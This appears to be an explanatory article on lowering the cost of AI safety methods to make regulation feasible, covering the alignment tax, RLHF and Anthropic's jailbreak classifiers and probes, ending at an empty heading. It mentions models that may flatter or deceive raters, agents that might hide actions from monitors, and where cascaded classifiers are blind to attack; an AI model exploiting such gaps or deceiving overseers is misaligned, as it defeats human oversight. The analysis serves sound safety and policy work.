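# Making known AI safety methods cheaper as a way to ease regulation

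## What it means to make AI safety cheaper

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend. A technical researcher entering the field can make an existing safety method cheaper, by reducing the computing, staff time or delay it involves, or look for a new one. Some researchers favor making existing methods cheaper because they expect companies to adopt inexpensive methods and governments to require them.

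A *known method* is a safety technique that already works to some degree on present models. One example is a safeguard classifier, the filter on a commercial chatbot that blocks a request for a nerve agent recipe. A *new method* is a technique that nobody has yet invented or shown to work, usually one meant for more capable systems. One example would be a test that reliably reveals whether a system smarter than its testers is hiding its aims. The line between the two is blurry, since a technique can work on one model in a laboratory and remain unproven everywhere else.

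### The safety tax

Researchers call the cost of making AI safe the *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this vocabulary took shape, defines it as the extra cost of making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want of it. The extra cost includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money.

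The wiki entry describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system, so it has no reason to release an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system at all. Real cases should fall between these extremes, though in a few the tax has been negative because the safety method improved the product.

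Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Yudkowsky had made a related argument, without the word "tax", in *aligning adds time*, a 2017 page on the Alignment Forum. He compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner, assuming both had the same ideas and similar computing resources. He argued that the careful project would need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. He supported this with analogies to space probes that nobody can repair after launch and to NASA software that cost 100 times the usual price per line and had almost no bugs. These analogies make a delay plausible, but none of them measures an AI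 project, and the 50 percent figure is a judgment.

Christiano distinguished between people finding the will to pay the tax and researchers reducing it. The EA Forum's *alignment tax*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives two routes to payment: persuading individual developers to pay, and helping groups coordinate to pay together. Researchers can reduce the tax by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align until they compete with the rest, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that companies already use. When Christiano posted the talk as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah commented that part of AI policy work amounts to improving society's ability to pay the tax.

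Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* restates the same choice in terms of a *safety budget*, the amount of usefulness a developer will give up for safety. Someone who wants more safety can try to enlarge the budget or to get more safety from the existing one. Making safety methods cheaper does the second directly. The argument that this would ease regulation adds the claim that governments will find it easier to require every developer to adopt the methods once the safety tax is small. The size of the tax may also depend on how capable the system is, and some writers plot this relation as a curve called a safety tax function.

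### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is how much worse the aligned model performs than the unaligned one. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, in the form of researchers, computing, and payments to the people who rate its answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into one safe enough to release.

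Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by how much more computing the aligned model needs when answering to regain the old score. If it needs T percent more, the performance tax is T percent. For example, the tax is 100 percent if a developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one.

Of the three costs, only the performance tax grows with usage. Suppose a company has spent $50 million building a model and will spend $10 million a year running it. Safety training lowers the model's score on programming problems from 80 to 76. The engineers can recover the four points by generating a second answer to one request in five, which adds 20 percent to the running cost, or $2 million a year. The safety training, including staff, raters and computing, costs $4 million, or 8 percent of what the model cost to build. It also takes ten weeks, during which customers would have paid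 $300,000 a week for the model without safety training, so the delay costs another $3 million. The first-year total is $9 million. If usage then grows tenfold, the performance tax rises to $20 million a year, while the other two costs do not recur until the company builds its next model.

Even then, these costs may shrink, because the company can reuse code and data. Leike recalled that at OpenAI the process took about nine months for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and about three by the time he wrote. He roughly guessed that aligning GPT-3 had cost 5 to 20 percent of its development cost, and he thought most of that sum would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

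How much a given tax harms a developer depends on the kind of competition it faces. Daniel Kokotajlo made this point before Leike. His *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) separates performance, cost and date, and describes a race in which the first system past some threshold takes control. A project with a system twice as capable and half as expensive would still lose that race if it finished 100 days late. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in an ordinary market, since customers can switch suppliers easily. But a much higher tax can be affordable if it applies only to a small part of the budget. If a developer uses AI systems to do alignment research, and the computing for that work would otherwise cost 1 percent of the development budget, a tax of 1,000 percent raises that only to 11 percent.

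Some costs fit Leike's scheme badly or not at all. Wrongly refused requests, such as when a chatbot won't tell a nurse the lethal dose of a painkiller, fit it only partly. Leike did count lost legitimate uses as a performance tax. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he noted that the products differed in other ways too. But a benchmark of school-style questions will hardly detect such refusals, so *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures them separately. It defines "safety cost" as the usefulness that safety training removes from answers to harmless requests. It compares each model with an unaligned version in the same language, so that a model's weaker ability in a language is not counted as a cost of safety.

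Staff attention is harder to see in the accounts. Yudkowsky's list of delays includes longer chains of approval and colleagues stopping to examine each proposed component. He also listed extra modules, and properties that every part of a system must have. These create integration work, because engineers have to fit a safeguard into software that already works, and they risk breaking it. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, considered what a handful of worried employees could achieve at a company that mostly does not share their concern. Their measures would have to be cheap, use little computing and demand little of colleagues, or the company would undo them.

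A developer that lets outside examiners see its model's internal workings, training data or test results may reveal trade secrets that competitors would pay for. This is a risk of loss rather than a direct expense, and a developer arguing with a regulator has some reason to overstate it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the safety method with the longest commercial record. A raw language model has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. The developer first pays people to write good answers to sample requests and trains the model to imitate those answers. People then rank several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the main model answers many more requests, the reward model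 scores the answers, and training shifts the main model toward answers that score well.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this to GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors and called the result InstructGPT. The training used about 13,000 sample requests for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the last stage. Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of a smaller InstructGPT to GPT-3's, though it had less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

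InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French, a loss known as an alignment tax. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text from the original training into the last stage. The revised model beat GPT-3 at sentence completion but still did worse on translation and two reading tests. The final training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's guess of 5 to 20 percent is higher because it also includes people, software and management. Ouyang and colleagues called the outcome good news for RLHF as a "low-tax alignment technique".

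Other early measurements suggested that the tax fell with model size. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested a simpler method than RLHF, which was to put a text before each request showing how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves. With this text, small models did markedly worse on some tests, while models of 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported the same pattern for RLHF, with "severe" taxes on small models and gains or no change for the two large ones. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared small open models, of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), that study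 found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced these losses more than the other remedies tested, but did not remove them. All of these models are weak by 2026 standards, and their scores are of historical interest.

The tax reappeared with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored the safety and damaged the reasoning. Papers in this line use "safety tax" in a narrower sense. *SAVeR²* (2026) writes $J_r(\theta_0)$ for a model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J_r(\theta)$ for its performance after, and takes the difference:

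$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

When $\Delta_r$ is negative, its size is the tax, so a model whose score falls from 70 to 66 has a tax of four points. This measure excludes staff, delay and running costs, so a paper can report a tax of zero for a method that is expensive to use. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce the tax, such as using better examples of safe reasoning or keeping the parameters that matter most for reasoning frozen during safety training.

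RLHF spread because customers liked the results. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size. By then, DeepMind and Anthropic were training assistants in much the same way. OpenAI also used RLHF for ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Commenters on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* cited that figure while arguing over how much of the success to credit to RLHF. Christiano thought that training on well-written sample dialogues would have done nearly as well, and that the free and convenient chat window mattered more. A critic replied that RLHF had turned an unsellable product into a sellable one and had drawn something like $10 billion of investment into making AI more capable. Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by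 one to four weeks.

That quarrel is one reason people disagree about whether RLHF counts as a success for safety. Another is that RLHF rewards a model for winning approval. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects the objections, including that such a model may learn to flatter its raters, or to deceive them when deception scores better. RLHF also made InstructGPT better at following instructions, which did not always make it safer. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage vanished, and when testers asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their work did not address the problems specific to superhuman systems, but they valued the practical feedback and pointed out that several proposals for aligning such systems use RLHF as a component.

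RLHF is a weak precedent for the argument about price. It was cheap, and companies adopted it without any law requiring them to, but it also improved their products. We therefore can't infer from its history whether they would adopt a safeguard that costs a little and doesn't benefit the customer.

### Running, adopting and proving

"Cheaper" can refer to three different costs, and work that lowers one may leave the others where they were.

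*Running cost* is the extra computing, longer wait or worse answers that a safeguard causes with each request. The total grows with use, so it is the biggest burden for companies with many customers. Researchers can measure running cost on their own machines, often as *overhead*, the extra computing as a percentage of what the model needs without the safeguard.

*The cost of first adoption* is what a company spends on choosing a safeguard, adapting it to its own models, fitting it into existing software and training staff to handle its alarms, all before the safeguard protects anyone. Suppose a filter adds 1 percent to the computing bill but takes six engineers four months to install. Halving that 1 percent would do little for a small firm that cannot spare the engineers, but a well-documented free package might help it a good deal.

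*The cost of proving compliance* arises when someone outside the company, usually a regulator, wants evidence that the safeguard is in place and works. It covers tests, records, auditors' fees and the exposure of trade secrets. A standard test that regulators accept would lower it, even if the safeguard didn't change. Without one, a company whose filter costs almost nothing to run may still have to pay outside specialists to spend weeks trying to break it, and pay them again for the next model.

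## The argument that cheaper safety leads to regulation

The case for making known methods cheaper runs from a research result to a law, and from the law to a lower risk of serious harm. It has five premises:

1. Research can cut a known method's cost by a large factor.
2. Cost is a main reason why companies do not use the method or governments do not require it.
3. When the cost falls, companies adopt the method, and governments can then require it.
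4. The required method still lowers risk on later systems, and developers do not cancel the gain by taking more risk.
5. The same researchers would not do more good by working on new methods.

The conclusion is that technical people who care about AI risk should spend their time making known methods cheaper, and it follows only if every premise is true. For example, a monitor might read everything an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) does on a company's network and stop the agent when it tries something dangerous. Suppose the monitor adds 20 percent to the computing bill, and a research team hopes to cut that to 1 percent.

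If premise 1 is false, the team works for two years, gets the figure down to 17 percent and persuades no one. If premise 2 is false, the team succeeds, but companies had left out the monitor because its false alarms interrupted customers' work, or legislators had refused to require it because they dislike AI rules in general. Shlegeris doubts that companies have the time or appetite even for safety measures that are not hard. If premise 3 is false, companies may ignore a cheap monitor because no customer asks for one, or most of them may adopt it but the legislature may still do nothing, leaving the most reckless company without one.

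Premise 4 is false if the monitor does not *carry over* to more capable systems, meaning that it stops working on them or becomes too expensive to use, perhaps because newer agents learn to hide what they are doing. It is also false if companies respond to the monitor by giving agents jobs they would once have thought too dangerous, and so lose the safety they had gained. Economists call this *risk compensation*. Premise 5 is a comparison, so it can be false even if the monitor works and the law passes, because the team may have given up the chance to find a new method that would have prevented more harm.

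The argument can be doubtful even if each of its five premises is plausible. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 percent. That estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because most of the premises can be partly true. For example, a monitor still prevents some harm if only half the industry adopts it, or if it works for three years before agents become too capable for it.

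### Karnofsky's exportable measures

Holden Karnofsky cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. He gave his version of the argument in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. In his account, someone at a company has an idea for reducing risk. The staff try it and find that it breaks in many ways and costs more than they expected. They fix it until a company can use it without falling behind its competitors, and then they try to get other companies to adopt it. Most of the effort comes at the start, as it did with subsidized research on solar power.

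His example was Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's classifiers for guarding against jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safety training. Karnofsky said that making such a system work at all takes a good amount of effort, and making it cheap and practical enough for other companies takes even more. Some of his other examples have little to do with computing, such as publishing a description of how a company wants its models to behave, or limiting how fast data can leave its network to make it harder for thieves to copy a model.

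He expects rivals to copy such measures partly because AI companies compete for staff, and many talented people prefer an employer they consider responsible. Open Philanthropy's experience funding cage-free egg campaigns also persuaded him that companies give in quickly when a request costs them little.

The link to regulation is what Karnofsky calls prototyping, in which companies try out a measure and fix its faults before legislators have to write a rule about it. He helped develop responsible scaling policies, in which a company states what protections it will put in place once its models reach certain abilities. He wanted regulators to learn from these policies but not copy them word for word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalled hoping that strong political will would turn companies' voluntary practices into a "floor" for regulation. If political will stayed weak,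 the practices might be the best anyone could get. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier post in which Karnofsky expected a broad consensus on pausing under certain conditions to make well-designed regulation easier to achieve.

Wiblin first objected that regulation seems the more direct solution, since a rule that binds every company means none of them pays for safety alone. Karnofsky agreed, and said that as far as he can tell, nobody can make the risk low unless government policy plays an important role, because high assurance requires everyone to follow the same rules. But he defended starting with companies on the grounds that they are far easier to influence. In animal welfare, he said, interested parties fought over every line of every law, while a handful of protesters could win a pledge from a company. He accepted that such pledges improve a situation but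 don't make it good.

Wiblin also asked how a company could bear a safety tax that its competitors avoid. Karnofsky answered that some of Anthropic's best people work there because it accepts the tax, and their talent helps to offset it. He added that a careful company can get large safety benefits from a very small tax, but conceded that fiercer competition might take away this flexibility.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes a revision of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy that Karnofsky led. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put protections in place while others did not. It also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly protections or even a pause. These arguments support Karnofsky's belief that companies need cheap measures.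 They also suggest that a voluntary approach can do little to get companies to use protections that stay expensive.

A further objection was that the least careful company may decide the outcome. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can try one model after another until he finds one with weak safeguards. Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic's precautions would achieve little if no other company took them. If most of the industry took them, however, he would expect the better-protected AI systems, which would then have most of the money and computing, to hold the rest in check. He thought a good outcome more likely than not in that case. His reasoning is weakest for biological weapons, which he named as a possible exception, because a single success could be catastrophic. For that danger, a law that covers the last few companies matters much more than another voluntary adopter.

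Karnofsky has a large personal interest in the question. He told Wiblin that he works at Anthropic, is married to its president and co-founder, and is "not exactly a neutral party". Wiblin put the family's financial stake in the tens and conceivably the hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and advised listeners to judge his arguments without trusting him. Any bias would probably favor a theory like his, in which a company reduces risk by staying at the front of the race. However, he does not defend premise 5. When Wiblin asked him to choose between incremental improvements and a push for much stronger policy, he said both were valuable and that people should go where they would do their best work.

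### Steinhardt's cheaper oversight

Jacob Steinhardt is a computer scientist who leads Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. In early 2026 he addressed technically skilled people who want to help govern AI. He argued that practices cannot become standard until they are cheap and replicable, and that governments cannot regulate what they cannot measure. He cited solar power and pasteurized milk among his precedents.

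Steinhardt's examples of cost mostly concern oversight. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, often spends months of staff time on one set of tests for AI agents. Its staff have to run many trials, find out how long people take to do the same tasks, and read the results to understand why an agent succeeded or failed. Transluce makes a tool, Docent, to speed up this kind of analysis. Steinhardt also wants audits to pose less risk to trade secrets. Auditors could test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment, without taking the model away. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove a fact about its training without revealing how it trained the model.

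These tools would lower the cost of proving compliance, which could matter for existing laws. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardized, up-to-date tools, but Steinhardt points out that developers still largely decide how to measure their own systems. A cheap test that anyone can repeat would make the requirement easier to enforce.

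However, testing a model does not make it safe. If an auditor finds that a model deceives its users, the developer still needs a way to correct it and a reason to do so. Several of the tools on Steinhardt's list are also at an early stage, so they are closer to new methods than to known ones. His argument therefore only indirectly supports work such as halving the running cost of a safeguard classifier.

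He nevertheless considers this work more valuable at present, for people with strong technical skills, than either safety research that ignores governance or policy work without a technical solution behind it. Safety researchers inside a company depend on the priorities of its leaders, who face commercial pressure. Engineers who go into politics give up their main advantage and compete with experienced professionals. He invited readers to join Transluce and similar organizations, so he too has an interest in the conclusion.

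One objection is that developers and customers should already be paying for cheaper tests, since developers want to know whether their systems work and customers want assurance. Steinhardt concedes that most buyers want checks for offensive language, false statements or legal compliance. Demand for harder tests, such as those for deception over a long task, is growing but still small. He replies that low demand makes early work more valuable, as it did for solar power before the market took off. This is reasonable if demand grows. But he also says that Docent became cheaper and better because his team worked through many users' problems, and a test with few users will improve more slowly.

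To those who blame a lack of political will, he replies that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack the measurements, inexpensive tests and well-specified options to do it well. Even if he is right, a government could decide to regulate first, then pay to develop these tools or require companies to develop them.

### AE Studio's negative tax

Judd Rosenblatt is chief executive of AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. The company makes a stronger claim in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), which describes a system that becomes more capable because of the properties that align it. AE Studio prefers this to a tax of zero, where alignment leaves capability unchanged, because companies and investors are pushing toward more capable AI regardless of warnings about risk. A method that adds both safety and capability would therefore spread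 even among developers who care only about capability.

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025) presented the idea to policymakers in Washington who associated "safety" with delay and lost market share. It argued that alignment, on balance, "is not a cost". For a military audience, AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* replaced the comparison to renewable energy with one to the F-16 fighter.

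If the tax is negative, market competition achieves most of what Karnofsky and Steinhardt hope cheap methods will let regulators achieve. AE Studio therefore proposed rewards for companies that adopt the best alignment methods, such as computing credits, grants and preference in government contracts, with no penalty for the others. The one requirement it suggested was that computing centers on federal land reserve part of their capacity for alignment research.

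The evidence is mixed. AE Studio relied on RLHF and on ten recent papers. One reports that training a small model to correct a larger model's answers made those answers more helpful, honest and harmless, which is the kind of result that would support the claim. But at least four of the others report better performance on mathematics, common-sense questions or planning. A model that checks its own arithmetic is more reliable, but it may be just as likely to deceive someone or help build a weapon. Another of the ten, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, reports a lower but still positive tax.

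Commenters on the 2024 post questioned whether a whole technique can have a negative tax. One gave the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. This will probably make the agent better at its job, but also considering whether the action is ethical will take slightly longer, so that part of the technique still has a small tax. AE Studio accepted that its label might be too simple, but maintained that researchers might still find a safety method so useful that companies would have to adopt it to remain competitive.

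The same problem affects AE Studio's comparison of GPT-4 with the raw model underneath it. GPT-4 is more useful and better behaved. But another commenter pointed out that training it to answer questions made it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while training it to refuse dangerous requests made it less dangerous and slightly less useful. A company could keep the training that customers like and leave out the training to refuse.

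A third commenter would count only the methods with a net cost as part of the alignment tax. If nine methods out of ten pay for themselves, companies will adopt those nine, and the tax is the cost of the tenth. AE Studio answered that some alignment methods may be the most cost-effective way to gain certain capabilities, which would explain why companies adopt the nine. A legislature still has to worry about the tenth, and premise 1 is about making that method cheaper.

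One reader of the 2025 post objected that superintelligent systems might arrive before any of this worked. The reply was that there might be enough time and that the attempt was worth making. The post says its ten methods are highly unlikely to be enough to align such systems, which is a serious concession on premise 4. Another reader asked whether a government could stop companies from collecting alignment subsidies for ordinary capability research. AE Studio's thesis makes that harder to prevent, because the more alignment and capability research overlap, the more easily a company can present one as the other.

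### Through companies or directly through law

There are two routes from a cheaper method to a legal requirement. In the voluntary route, which is Karnofsky's, a few companies adopt the method, their competitors copy it, and a government then requires it of the rest. Companies that already use the method have less reason to fight the rule and may support it, since it makes their rivals pay too. This route needs all five premises, including both steps of premise 3. Premise 2 has to be true of companies, meaning that cost is what keeps them from using the method. Voluntary adoption has some benefit even if no law passes.

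In the direct route, researchers show that a method is affordable, legislators or regulators require it, and companies adopt it because they must. Premises 1, 4 and 5 matter as much as before. Premise 3 becomes easier to satisfy, because adoption is no longer voluntary. Premise 2 now requires that cost be a main reason why governments have not acted. This is a claim about *political feasibility*, which is how likely legislators are to pass a rule and keep it, given who supports and opposes it and how strongly.

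The routes also call for different savings. A large AI company deciding whether to adopt a monitor cares most about its running cost. Legislators also have to consider small companies and need some way to check compliance, so cheaper installation or a standard test may help them more.

The writer Scott Alexander estimates that the American safety rules under discussion would add only 1 to 2 percent overhead. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that this figure holds only if a company can keep testing strictly separate from its other work. If Alexander is right, the rules are already cheap, so reducing their cost would remove little opposition. If his critic is right, researchers should look for savings by making testing less disruptive to other work.

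Governments sometimes regulate before costs fall. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* in September 2026 that California had passed a law setting up a framework for independent organizations to test advanced models before release. California passed it while people were still questioning whether AI oversight was possible or affordable. If these organizations find enough work, they will have a reason to make testing cheaper, and costs will fall after the law has passed. Steinhardt's tools would still be useful to them.

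Voluntary adoption can make a law less likely, since companies can cite their good behavior as proof that nobody needs to compel them. Whether that happens depends partly on what the companies ask for. Writing as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with the voluntary steps his company was taking toward them.

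## How far research has cut the cost of known methods

Premise 1 is that research can cut a known method's cost by a large factor. The best-documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, the Anthropic safeguard that Karnofsky used as his example. In January 2025, it added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model it protected. A year later, Anthropic had a successor that added about 1 percent. For a company that spends $10 million a year running its model, that would cut the safeguard's annual cost from $2.37 million to about $100,000.

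### A classifier trained from written rules

A safeguard classifier has to learn from examples of what to block and what to allow. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) produced these examples from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the permitted subjects included high-school chemistry and common medications, and the forbidden ones included buying or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers on each subject. The team then had them translated and reworded for variety, and trained two classifiers on the results.

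The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The developer can guard against a new danger by rewriting the constitution and generating new examples.

The first prototype was far too expensive to sell because its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding. It also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The team then lengthened the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and switched to classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. A version that covered only chemical weapons blocked about 95 percent of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, while the model alone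 blocked 14 percent. It refused an additional 0.38 percent of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19. This version had the 23.7 percent overhead. The improved method refused about 1.74 percent of traffic when it used the prototype's wider constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Anthropic next replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless when checked alone (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the cost rose by 50 percent because a larger model now had to process the answers.

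To bring the cost down, the team used a *cascade*, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The small classifier can afford many false alarms, since users never notice them. It refuses nothing itself, and the larger classifier clears most of what it receives. The cost of a cascade is

$$C = C_1 + f \cdot C_2$$

where $C_1$ is the cost of the cheap check, $C_2$ is the cost of the expensive one, and $f$ is the fraction of traffic passed on.

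In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic to it. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 1 unit, the cascade cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounted for 77 percent of that total. Even if it had passed on nothing, the cost could not have fallen below 0.33 units, so any further large saving had to come from the first stage.

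### Reusing the model's own computation

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose its next token and then normally discards them. A *probe* is a very small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

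$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability $p$ that the conversation is harmful.

A probe takes very little computation because it reuses activations the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which they describe as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. With one multiplication and one addition per activation, a probe needs about 377 thousand operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

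In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several monitors that need little computation on requests for help with biological weapons. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the guarded model's size. A classifier made by retraining only the last layer of a copy of the guarded model, which let it share all the earlier computation, did slightly better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. Using either method as the first stage of a cascade cut the computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

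However, some of these overhead figures are only illustrative. Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the study assumed an overhead of 0.1 percent for a probe and 4.25 percent for the retrained layer. The recorded attacks were also aimed at other safeguards, so nobody had tried to defeat the probes directly. This gap is serious for a cascade because the more compute-intensive classifier never receives anything that the first stage lets through.

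Anthropic's probe had to score each answer as it was being written, but each training example had only one label for the whole conversation. A conversation that ends badly may begin innocently, and ordinary training would train the probe to flag the innocent opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. With both changes, about 1.4 percent of recorded jailbreak attempts succeeded, almost as low a rate as with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

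### Combining the scores

In the final system, a probe reads everything and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the two scores, each taken before its conversion into a probability:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses whenever $z$ is above zero. If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, $z$ is 0.65 and the system refuses. If the classifier is more confident that the conversation is harmless and gives −3, $z$ is −0.25 and the system answers.

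The probe made the safeguard more accurate as well as cheaper. Averaging it with the classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Combining two classifiers improved accuracy less because they are more likely to be wrong about the same conversations.

Since the probe itself costs almost nothing, the total is about 0.055 units, or about eight times less than the first cascade's 0.43. This matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their comparison of the four systems is as follows:

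| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Some of the saving came from newer models and better software. The costs in the table imply that having the newer classifier read everything would cost about 64 on the table's scale, compared with 150 for the older exchange classifier. So the newer classifier cut the cost by a factor of about 2.3 (the paper gives a rounder figure of 3), and sending it only 5.5 percent of traffic cut the cost by a further factor of 18. Most of the reduction therefore came from research on the safeguard, as premise 1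 requires.

### What the percentages are measured against

The 23.7 percent and 1 percent figures have different baselines. The first is a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model. The same safeguard adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. For example, a filter that costs $1 adds 20 percent if the model's answers cost $5, but 4 percent if they cost $25.

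The table avoids this problem because it compares the safeguards with one another. The final system uses 3.5 percent as much compute as the last generation, and 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent. This is only a rough check, since the last-generation system in the table used a smaller output classifier than the one from January 2025, but it suggests that the change of baseline explains little of the fall. The paper claims a fortyfold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which used more compute than the system it replaced. Relative to the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold.

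In Anthropic's newer comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent of traffic with the last-generation system to 0.05 percent with the final one, which refuses slightly more than either of the intermediate systems. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 percent because it starts from the 0.38 percent measured in the 2025 test on 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so a chemist may meet far more refusals than the average across all traffic.

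The cheapest system in the table also appears to be the hardest to defeat, but this rests on few cases. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if one attack got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the last-generation system and one in 198,000 on the final system. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none, so it is not certain that the final system is stronger. It is much less likely to be twice as weak as the last-generation system, because the chance of finding so few weaknesses would then be about 0.5 percent. These calculations assume that the testers were equally skilled and that their attempts were independent, which can be only roughly true.

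Anthropic's paid testers found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works on most dangerous questions in a field) for either the cascade or the final system. Experts outside the bounty program found some for the cascade, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The overhead figures cover only running costs. The first prototype took an estimated 4,720 hours of testing, and Anthropic paid the testers $95,000. The final system took about 1,700 hours, which is close to one person's working year. A developer also has to train a new probe for each new model, because a probe reads the activations of one particular model. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually cannot install a probe, because it has no access to the activations.

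### Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe

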